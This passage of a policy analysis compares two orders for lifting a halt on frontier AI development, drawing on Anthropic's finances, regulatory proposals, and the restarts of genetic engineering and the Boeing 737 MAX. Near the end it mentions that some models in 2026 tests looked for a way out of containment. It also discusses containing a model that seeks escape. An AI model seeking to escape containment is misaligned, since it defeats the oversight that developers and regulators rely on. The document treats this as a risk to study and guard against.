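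Outside evaluators can make the other rules credible if the company can't choose what they check. They also need somebody to report to. If METR could have given its unredacted findings to a regulator, Anthropic could have kept its methods from competitors and officials would still have known how fast it was progressing. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists evaluators with employee-like access among the five principles that Amodei wants in law, so at least one large developer accepts the idea in general.

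A limit on how far a company's internal models can be ahead of public ones would address concentrated power, and narrowing that gap is also one of the aims of Plan A. If the law set the limit at three months of old-pace progress, a company moving at double speed would reach it in six weeks. Under release-first, the rule would be easy to follow because the company has no stronger finished model to withhold. Under training-first, it almost forces the company to either shelve B or release it, and a company under commercial pressure will prefer to release it. Regulators would have to make clear that if B isn't safe to release, the company must comply by not using it. They would also have to choose carefully how to measure the gap, since Model 2 was only about a month ahead on AECI but much further ahead on research problems.

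Anthropic, which already works with embedded evaluators, has also voluntarily adopted a waiting period, which it describes as an experiment. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Staff may still use the model for safety research and other work, and may use older models for anything.

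That last permission makes the effect very small. The progress lost is the length of the wait multiplied by the fractional drop in speed. If older models already bring research to 1.8 times the old pace and the new one would bring it to 2, the company works at 90% of its potential speed for 14 days and loses 1.4 days. Häggström, who finds the offer absurdly weak, supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI starts improving itself. Six waits would delay progress by 84 days if all research stopped during them, but by only 8.4 days if each lost 1.4. The delay would be longer if each new model helped research much more than the last one did. The wait's value as a chance to test the model is a separate matter.

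As worded, the rule also starts the wait only after training. In the example, staff have early versions of B from the start of month 7, two months before its training ends. Anthropic's staff likewise used an early version of Mythos Preview for weeks before the company announced it. Unless the rule covers such versions, a company could do much of the research it wants before the wait begins.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Under the training-first order, that wait could let rival labs use B for capabilities research before its own developer. B finishes training at the end of month 8 and goes on general release at the start of month 10, when rivals could buy access, but its developer would have to wait until the end of month 10 or 11. To prevent this, the law would have to apply the wait to every frontier developer, including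 those that didn't train the model, or postpone general release until the wait was over.

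## Commercial and political pressure under each order

Model B's developer loses money if it is barred from releasing the model or from training it. Either loss gives the company a reason to argue for ending the rest of the halt, whether or not the safety work is finished. The pressure builds differently under each order, and there is evidence for only some of the steps.

### From a finished model to its release

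Under the training-first order, the company pays to train B before it can sell B to customers. Once training is over, a rational company would ignore the money already spent but still consider the revenue B could bring in. With the model trained and the chips running, B could start earning that revenue within a week if its release were permitted.

B also loses value while it waits. Lotz quotes Amodei saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a six-month hold could take up most of the time when B is better than anything rivals sell.

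Internal use relieves some of this pressure, because a company can benefit from B without selling it. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's investor prospectus, that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A developer with that plan might tolerate a long release freeze if its staff could use B. It would then push hardest against limits on internal use, the rules that do most to make training-first safe.

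### From sales to the next training run

Under the release-first order, sales of A can pay for the chips and staff needed to train B. Customers build A into their products while rivals study its answers, and the company's shrinking lead gives it a reason to train B.

Customers' dependence on A makes it hard to freeze A again, but it doesn't create much demand to train B. A business that relies on A has a strong reason to oppose A's withdrawal. It may not care when B arrives, however, and may dislike having to retest all its software.

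Rivals are a more likely source of pressure. Amodei, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. A company outside the halt could copy much of what A can do and then keep training. Under training-first, outsiders can't copy B this way because they can't send it questions.

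| Order | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training-first | The company pays for computing whether or not it sells B | Strong: Anthropic's spending commitments |
| Training-first | B loses value while it waits | Moderate: narrow leads between companies, and falling prices |
| Training-first | The company presses for release | Mixed: Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview after nine weeks, but planned no release of Model 2 |
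| Release-first | Sales of A pay for B | Moderate: sales are large, but Anthropic also has a great deal of cash |
| Release-first | Customers depend on A | Moderate: existing customers are spending much more |
| Release-first | Rivals learn from A | Moderate: Amodei's complaints about distillation |
| Release-first | The company presses to train B | Indirect: Anthropic's stated need to keep up with rivals |

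Suppose, for illustration, that A and B would each add $1 billion a month to the company's revenue. In the example from the start of this comparison, the two orders would then cost the company similar amounts. Training-first delays A's general release by five months, which costs $5 billion, and release-first delays B by six months, which costs $6 billion.

The rewards for lobbying are very different, however. Under training-first, a company that gets the release freeze lifted one month early can sell both models in month 9, when B is supposed to be in testing, and earn an extra $2 billion immediately. Under release-first, a company that gets the training limit lifted a month early still has B's testing ahead of it. It earns an extra $1 billion, but only six months later, and only if the training goes well and regulators then allow B's release.

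Commercial pressure is probably more dangerous under training-first, because it is strongest when the model is nearly ready to sell, and giving in at that point removes the last check before release.

### Evidence from Anthropic's finances

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

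The loss came mainly from $5 billion of computing that Anthropic had rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. The company has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, says this covers the next two decades. The payments will probably be uneven, but spread equally over twenty years they would come to about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

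These commitments are a reason to keep the chips busy, but the chips can either train B or serve A's customers. A full halt would waste the most capacity, so the commitments favour lifting part of it quickly, without clearly favouring either order.

Anthropic could probably afford to withhold B for six months, and it could afford to train B without selling A first. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That would cover more than three years of the average commitment with no revenue, though the company has other bills. The IPO then raised another $81 billion, according to the Associated Press (AP). A smaller developer might be much less able to wait.

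Prices may be a better guide to the pressure than the company's bank balance. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and price cuts introduced with new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and suggests that competitors' price cuts may be responsible. During a long training limit, companies couldn't escape a price war by offering a much better model, so each would have a stronger reason to want the limit lifted, even if customers liked the low prices.

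The argument that customers depend on Claude is based on how quickly existing customers have increased their spending. Rijo puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that these customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and about 250 had brought in more than $10 million. Withdrawing a widely used model would therefore upset many large businesses at once. Their spending doesn't prove that they are stuck with Claude, though, because some could presumably switch to another company's model.

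The June suspension is a poor test of this. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Quarterly revenue doesn't isolate their reaction because it combines sales of every product over three months. The slower growth that followed isn't clear evidence of the suspension's effect either, since Mowshowitz lists several other possible causes, including disappointing Opus models, strong competition from Astra and a seasonal dip.

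One cause on that list is customers' trouble with Fable's data retention, which helps Anthropic catch attacks on its safeguards. A measure that makes release safer may thus reduce sales. If so, the pressure continues after the freeze ends, because the company can win back customers by weakening the conditions of the release.

### What the share price can tell us

In August, when OpenAI had its largest reinforcement learning run on hold, Heath (2026) found it hard to imagine a publicly traded company doing the same without a strong market reaction. Anthropic did something similar on November 30, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Nolan reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the training delay.

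The rise in the share price doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and Amodei's essay also covered a pause in releases, staff moves and proposed laws. Any of these could have moved the price, as could ordinary trading in a newly listed company. The rise shows only that shares don't have to fall as soon as a company announces a delay.

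Shareholders also have unusually little power to make Anthropic train or release B sooner. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. A low share price could still hurt the company by making it harder to raise money or attract staff who expect shares as part of their pay.

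### Rivals and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Fear of falling behind may be harder to resist than pressure from lost revenue. In June, Anthropic called for governments and companies to create an option to pause frontier development together. It declined to stop alone, arguing that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" because whoever kept going could take the lead, as Quartz reported.

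Employees made a related request on July 28 in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its first 1,134 signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it soon had more than 1,200 signatories and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

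The letter's signatories wanted the ability to slow down and did not ask for an immediate halt. They were concerned about AI systems taking over AI research, which depends mainly on training and internal use. A release freeze alone would do little about that, so the letter fits better with keeping the training limit in place longer.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one lab from slowing down alone. This pressure is a real problem, but also a convenient reason to carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused parts of their training for weeks without waiting for others, so competition seems to limit how long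 a lab can pause alone more than whether it can pause at all.

Companies have more to gain from cheating under release-first than under training-first. Suppose two equally advanced companies have agreed to a halt. Under release-first, one could secretly train its own version of B. If it succeeded, the honest company would need six months to train and test a rival, which makes cheating very tempting. Under training-first, both companies already have finished models. If one released its model early, everyone would know that day and the other could respond within days. The cheat would gain little, but a single breach could still end the freeze for everyone.

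Countries outside the agreement put more pressure on the training limit than on the release limit. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear a slowdown would give China the lead, partly because models with published weights are already closing the gap. Officials with that fear may find training-first easier to accept because it would let the United States keep developing stronger models while release is blocked. They would have less reason to object to release-first if inspectors could confirm that China was observing the same training limit.

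The stock market gives politicians another reason to lift a halt quickly. According to Axios, companies tied to expectations about AI make up about 40% of the market's value, and a record third of American wealth is in those same shares. A long halt on either training or release that hurt those companies would also hurt many voters' savings.

Voters may care more about one limit than the other, but pollsters have to ask about training and release separately to find out. Someone who says AI should slow down might be worried about superintelligence, or might just want fewer chatbots in schools, so a government would learn very little from that answer about which limit to lift first.

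Release-first faces weaker commercial pressure but stronger strategic pressure. I expect it to last longer if the main rivals have all stopped training and can check on one another. If one country stops alone, its training limit may be the first part of the halt to fail.

### The antitrust suit and accusations of self-interest

Companies that coordinate a slowdown risk breaking antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the coordination largely took place on September 12. Amodei published an essay that day calling for slower development, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their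 subscriptions less valuable.

The suit shows why companies might hesitate to set a common date for ending a halt, even though publicly agreeing with a competitor's essay is very different from signing a secret deal, and several people can support the same policy without agreeing to follow it. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies could begin the work without one.

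A joint release freeze would probably be easier to attack on antitrust grounds than a joint training limit. Customers could point to a finished model that companies had agreed not to sell them, whereas nobody can say exactly what an untrained model would have been worth. A government mandate would be legally safer than a private agreement, whichever restriction is lifted first. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

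The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also objected to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements". His objection has some merit, because a company with the best released model could profit from a training limit that stopped competitors from overtaking it, and a crackdown on distillation would protect its lead further. Release-first would suit such a company. A company that was behind might prefer to train a better model before anything new went on sale.

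Other critics think the leading companies aren't slowing down nearly enough. Nolan describes more than 100 people protesting outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Some safety researchers have left the company, and several argue that it has pushed the whole industry toward doing this.

Amodei argues that a leading company can persuade competitors to copy its safety practices, partly because job candidates and customers prefer responsible developers. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. As one example of a commercial sacrifice, Axios reported that product teams paused work on new features while colleagues moved to security. Regulators can ask whether a company will accept conditions that cost it money and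 that it can't later change by itself, without having to settle whether its motive is sincere.

### Commitments that could withstand the pressure

Exit conditions are easiest to write before anyone knows how much waiting will cost. Under training-first, regulators should set the test for B's release before B's training begins, when the company has no finished product to sell. Under release-first, they should set the conditions for training B before A goes on sale. Those conditions should depend on whether the company can secure and control B, not on how popular A is.

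People can rewrite a promise when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic once promised to pause whenever a model's abilities outran its safeguards, but version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped this in February, according to *The pause Anthropic deleted*. A pause now requires the company's leaders to decide both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the danger is material. Anthropic argued that stopping while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe. That may be true, but it means a voluntary promise is least reliable when competition is fiercest. A law could let regulators tighten a condition immediately but require, say, 90 days' notice before they loosen it, although correcting an overly strict condition would then take longer.

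Outside approval takes the final decision away from the company that would profit from it. AP reports that Amodei wants rules that require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and that allow dangerous training and releases to be blocked. The most important approval is for B's large training run under release-first and for B's release under training-first, which should also require an earlier approval for internal use.

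Officials face pressure too, and they can use their power for purposes other than safety. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal court largely sided with the company in August and found the government's actions retaliatory, but that in September an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a security risk. A company in such a dispute would have reason to doubt that officials would judge B only on safety.

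Written reasons and a right of appeal would help. Giving more than one body the power to refuse would also help, since a company would then have to persuade all of them. According to Lotz, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas. That would make it harder to end a halt by lobbying the federal government alone, but it would also make the rules more complicated.

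Regulators also have to decide whether a training limit ends or continues if nobody acts. If it expires in month 10 unless officials renew it, companies have an incentive to delay the decision. If it lasts until officials lift it, companies have to make a case for lifting it. Anthropic's own training delay is closer to the first type, since it ends in January unless the company extends it.

Under release-first, the training limit should therefore continue by default, while permission to sell A could expire every six months unless the evidence still supported it. Under training-first, the release freeze should continue by default, and permission to train should expire at each new level of capability. Continuing restrictions by default could make a temporary halt permanent if officials never get round to ending it, but a fixed deadline for a reasoned decision would reduce that risk without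 making approval automatic. Few people will believe that regulators would let permission for A expire and switch off a model that thousands of businesses rely on. Regulators could make the threat more believable by requiring the company to keep an older model ready as a replacement.

Shared timing would protect careful companies from losing customers to hasty ones. Under training-first, regulators could bar all companies from releasing a B-class model before a common date. Under release-first, they could set the earliest date for new training runs and the same computing cap for everyone. Companies that hadn't met their own safety conditions by the common date would still have to wait, because otherwise the date would become an excuse to release unfinished work.

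That exception brings back some of the competitive pressure, because a company that fails its tests is held back while its rivals go ahead. A shared date also doesn't bind developers outside the agreement, and several powerful new models could reach the public in the same week. Regulators could space out the releases, but the companies would then fight over who goes first. Under release-first, regulators could instead stagger the start of training, which would give inspectors fewer new runs to check at once but would leave the last company to start behind its rivals.

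## How other halted technologies were restarted

Nobody has lifted a full AI halt in either order, but regulators have restarted other technologies in stages. In the 1970s, US officials let genetic engineering resume inside laboratories years before they allowed engineered organisms outdoors. In 2020, Boeing resumed building the 737 MAX airliner before regulators let it carry passengers again. Both cases resemble the training-first order, because work in laboratories and factories resumed before its products reached the public.

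| | Genetic engineering | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| First to return | Contained laboratory work, under rules issued in June 1976 | Production, in May 2020 |
| Second to return | Field tests, including frost-protection bacteria in April 1987 | Passenger flights, which US regulators allowed from November 2020 |
| Evidence from the first step | Experience of containing organisms | Very little about safety in flight, which engineers tested separately |
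| Who controlled the second step | A research agency, then also the courts and an environmental regulator | Aviation regulators in each country |
| Gap | Nearly eleven years for the bacteria, less for some other organisms | Just under six months |

### Genetic engineering in the laboratory and outdoors

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have taken from one organism and inserted into another. In 1974, researchers in the field called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments until an international meeting could consider the hazards. The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. On June 23, 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued rules for its own laboratories and those it funded, effective the same day (NIH, 1976).

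The rules allowed some laboratory experiments under specified conditions and banned five categories of work. One was the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA, according to the history in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, a 1985 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. NIH relied on physical containment, such as secure laboratories, and biological containment, the use of organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory. In its environmental study, NIH warned that if a dangerous organism escaped and multiplied, ending the experiments would not stop it from spreading.

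In 1978, NIH gave its director the power to make exceptions to the bans, citing its experience with the rules and growing knowledge of the risks. Officials were therefore acting on evidence from the first step. The director could approve a release that presented "no significant risk to health or the environment", but this standard didn't specify how to establish that. He suggested that clearer standards might follow, but none were issued.

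The director approved an outdoor test of engineered corn in August 1981 and one of tomatoes and tobacco in April 1983, but practical problems stopped both. In June 1983 he approved a test by scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, who had removed a gene from bacteria that help ice form on plants. They hoped the altered bacteria would protect crops from frost.

Environmental groups sued, and on May 18, 1984, a week before the test was due to start, a judge blocked it. The judge also barred NIH from approving any other releases. The appeals court lifted that wider ban in 1985 but continued to block the Berkeley test until NIH had properly assessed its environmental effects.

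Eight years of laboratory work had done little to answer the court's question. The laboratories were designed to contain organisms, so a good record there mostly showed that containment worked, not how bacteria would behave in a potato field. In February 1984, a congressional report also concluded that NIH's advisory committee had too little expertise and too narrow a remit to evaluate environmental hazards.

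By 1987, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was also issuing permits. On April 24, the company Advanced Genetic Sciences applied similar bacteria to 2,400 strawberry plants on a fifth of an acre in California. The Berkeley scientists began their own test five days later. *Pending and Potential Planned Introductions of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, a survey from early 1988, notes that the company's test also measured how well the bacteria survived and spread. Similar bacteria already occurred in nature through random mutation, which was a better reason to expect little harm than a clean laboratory record.

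The gap of nearly eleven years applies to these bacteria, but researchers had tested other engineered organisms outdoors earlier. The same survey records that scientists at Baylor University and Texas A&M tested an engineered pig vaccine in 1984 without consulting their local biosafety committees. NIH's advisers later criticised the researchers but also found that ambiguous rules had contributed to the confusion. In 1985, the appeals court wrote that nobody had ever released such an organism into the general environment, so the judges either hadn't heard of the pig vaccine or didn't count it. In 1986, a company tested engineered tobacco in North Carolina, and American researchers took part in tests of engineered vaccines in Argentina and New Zealand.

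Release began unevenly while the most famous case was held up in court. NIH's rules applied only to institutions it funded and relied on researchers to report their own work. A freeze on AI releases would have similar gaps if it covered only some developers or stopped at a national border. By September 1989, US agencies had issued about 80 permits for field tests, mostly of plants, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

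### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model on March 13, 2019. During the grounding, Boeing could still build new aircraft but could not deliver them. On December 16, with about 400 in storage, Boeing (2019) announced that it would suspend production in January, partly to prioritize delivering the stored aircraft.

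Boeing resumed production of the 737 MAX at a low rate on May 27, 2020, according to its *Renton restart* (2020). AIN's *More Covid-related Job Cuts Coming at Boeing* (2020) reports that the company had 450 undelivered aircraft by October. The FAA did not lift the grounding until November 18, after 20 months.

Boeing, not the regulator, had stopped and restarted production. The factory built most of the stockpile in 2019, when it ran for more than nine months while passenger flights were forbidden. That period is at least as good a parallel for the training-first order as the 2020 restart.

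Work on redesigning the Boeing 737 MAX provided the useful evidence about whether the design was safe to fly, while building more aircraft revealed very little. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) sets out that work. Investigators and regulators identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the crashes. Boeing then submitted new software that used two flight control computers at once, and engineers tested how it responded to failures. Airline crews tried the new procedures, auditors checked how Boeing had developed the software, and the FAA and Boeing flew the modified aircraft.

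AIN reports that the MAX made 1,400 test flights for American, European and Canadian regulators, totaling more than 3,000 hours. Even if every flight had gone perfectly, the 3/*n* rule would have put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 470 flights, which is far too high for an airliner. The argument for returning the MAX to service therefore had to rest on understanding and correcting the faults, with flight tests as a check on the repair.

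Before the MAX could carry passengers again, Boeing and the airlines had to meet several conditions:

- Airlines had to make the design changes that the FAA specified.
- Pilots had to complete new training, under a programme that the FAA had approved for each US airline.
- Airlines had to carry out maintenance on aircraft that had been standing idle.
- FAA staff had to inspect every aircraft built since the grounding, in person.

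These conditions were much more specific than NIH's test for releasing organisms. The FAA could write them because it knew what had gone wrong, whereas NIH was trying to judge harms that nobody had seen. An AI regulator might be able to write a similar list after a particular jailbreak or a break-in by a model. This would be harder for Model B, whose most important faults could be new.

Other countries' regulators made their own decisions about the 737 MAX, but the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* warned that the United States could restrict foreign aircraft if their home regulators didn't require the same changes or equally safe ones. A government that reopens its AI market before others do would need a similar rule for foreign models.

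The return was gradual even after the FAA approved it. Boeing expected to deliver about half of the stored aircraft by the end of 2021 and most of the rest in 2022. Boeing (2021) reported that by January 25, 2021, it had delivered more than 40 aircraft and five airlines had flown over 2,700 revenue flights. Even if none of those flights had a serious failure, that would only put the rate of serious failures below one in 900.

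In April 2021, less than five months after the grounding ended, Boeing recommended that airlines temporarily stop flying some of the aircraft. The FAA (2021) attributed this to a manufacturing problem that could affect a backup power control unit, which was separate from the flight control software that had led to the grounding. Even if regulators set very detailed conditions for fixing the failure that caused a halt, they still need a way to withdraw the product when a different failure appears.

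### Whether the stockpile affected the regulator

Boeing had obvious reasons to want its finished aircraft in service, as an AI company would with a finished model. On November 11, 2019, it said it hoped to resume deliveries before the end of the year, and its share price jumped. Levin and Johnsson (2019), in *FAA Will Take Over Final Approval of Boeing 737 Max Jets*, cite two people familiar with the matter who said that Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, also phoned the head of the FAA to ask that deliveries be allowed to begin.

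Airlines were losing money too. Southwest's chief executive said the flying ban had cut the airline's operating income by $830 million that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing CEO chastised by FAA chief* (2019).

The stockpile made the FAA stricter. The agency had allowed Boeing's employees to issue airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each new aircraft, on its behalf. On November 26, the FAA took this power back for the MAX. In a letter to Boeing quoted by Levin and Johnsson, the FAA explained that the backlog was much larger than any previous one and that the agency hadn't considered such a situation when it delegated the power.

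The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, then summoned Muilenburg to a meeting in December. The agency told lawmakers that Boeing's schedule was unrealistic and that some of the company's public statements seemed meant to force a faster decision. Boeing had hoped the FAA would approve its software by the middle of that month. The FAA lifted the grounding eleven months later.

A regulator that resists a company's timetable may still let the company influence its tests, however. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Releases Committee’s FAA Investigation Report* (2020) lists a finding that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to a failure. DW's *Boeing 737 Max cockpit testing criticized* reports the FAA's reply that the committee's report contained unsubstantiated allegations. The finding doesn't mention the stockpile, so it isn't evidence that the stockpile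 led Boeing to influence the tests. If the committee was right, its finding is a good reason for B to have outside evaluators choose the scenarios and run the tests themselves.

The pandemic also makes the FAA's resistance to pressure harder to interpret. Air travel collapsed in 2020, so airlines had much less need for new aircraft during most of the year in which the FAA was deciding. The best evidence that the agency could withstand pressure is from late 2019, when airlines still wanted to fly the MAX. An AI regulator might have to decide about B while demand was growing quickly.

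### Returning final approval to Boeing

The FAA said in 2019 that it would keep the power to issue certificates until Boeing could show that its quality control was adequate, which took more than six and a half years.

The last stage was an unusually good example of lifting a restriction in steps. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency. Over eight months, the FAA found similar production quality whichever one issued the certificates. The FAA (2026) therefore returned the power to Boeing for all aircraft of both types from July 20, while continuing its own inspections and audits.

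The trial compared approvals for the same types of aircraft over the same period, so a general improvement in Boeing's factories couldn't account for a difference between the two sets of approvals. But Boeing knew which weeks it was handling approvals and had a strong incentive to be careful in those weeks.

An AI regulator could use this method for routine decisions. For example, the company and an outside evaluator could take turns approving new reinforcement learning environments, and a third party could count the faults each missed. But the method needs many similar cases. Boeing was building 42 MAX aircraft a month in late 2019, while a developer finishes only a few frontier models a year, and each is different. Alternating approvals would therefore help little in deciding whether to release B.

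### How AI differs from aircraft and bacteria

Boeing's 450 stored MAX aircraft stayed parked and couldn't help design the next aircraft, so when the FAA took six more months, it had more time to examine a design that mostly stayed the same. If regulators take six more months to review B, staff may be using B in the meantime to build something stronger. The MAX is therefore a better guide to a training-first process in which B stays in storage except for tests.

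Aircraft are also expensive to keep. Boeing had to store them at sites from the Pacific Northwest to San Antonio, and the growing stockpile was part of why it suspended production. A model's weights fit on a few disks, so regulators shouldn't expect storage to limit how many withheld models a developer accumulates.

Laboratory organisms resemble AI more closely than aircraft do in that they can spread by copying. Releasing a living organism is like publishing a model's weights, since nobody can reliably recall either. Returning the MAX to service was more like opening hosted access, because airlines could park the aircraft again, as they did in April 2021. Regulators have good reason to wait longer before an irreversible release, but this probably explains only part of why the bacteria took so much longer than the aircraft. Lawsuits, local opposition and the lack of clear standards also delayed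 the bacteria.

But NIH designed its containment rules for accidents, such as a bacterium escaping through a torn glove or an open drain. Early laboratory organisms couldn't do research, write code, find a flaw in the laboratory's security or persuade someone to open the door. A company containing B has to plan for accidents and also for a model that looks for a way out, as some models did during the tests of 2026.

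Biologists could also build a weakness into an organism. The 1988 survey describes how an EPA laboratory developed a small piece of DNA with a gene for breaking down a pollutant. Once the pollutant was gone, the DNA destroyed that gene. A company can similarly build safeguards into B, but anyone who steals the weights can remove many of them with further training.

The second step could also happen much faster with AI. In October 2020, Boeing expected to spend about two years delivering most of its stored aircraft, which would give regulators time to notice problems while the fleet was still small. A developer can give millions of people access to B in an afternoon. The return would be similarly gradual only if regulators required it, for example by limiting the number of users each week.

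### What two restarts can suggest

Both cases suggest that permitting the first step doesn't necessarily produce the evidence needed for the second. Contained experiments didn't answer the court's environmental question, and producing the MAX didn't settle whether it was safe to fly. That supports setting the test for B's release before its training begins. The MAX case also suggests that a regulator with clear legal authority and control over final approval can resist pressure from a company with a large stock of finished products, at least for a while.

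Neither case can show that training first is safer than releasing first, because release did not come first in either. A fair comparison would need similar technologies that returned to public use while developing stronger versions was still banned. Even then, the hazards, regulators and public mood would differ between cases, and any of these could matter more than the order.

A good outcome wouldn't prove much either, because if the frost-protection bacteria were harmless all along, releasing them in 1976 would have looked as safe as releasing them in 1987.

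A comparison of restarts also leaves out halts that never ended. In 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident, but it became part of a complete phase-out. Anyone who studied only restarts would underestimate how often temporary halts become permanent, and could not learn whether the order of lifting restrictions affects that risk.
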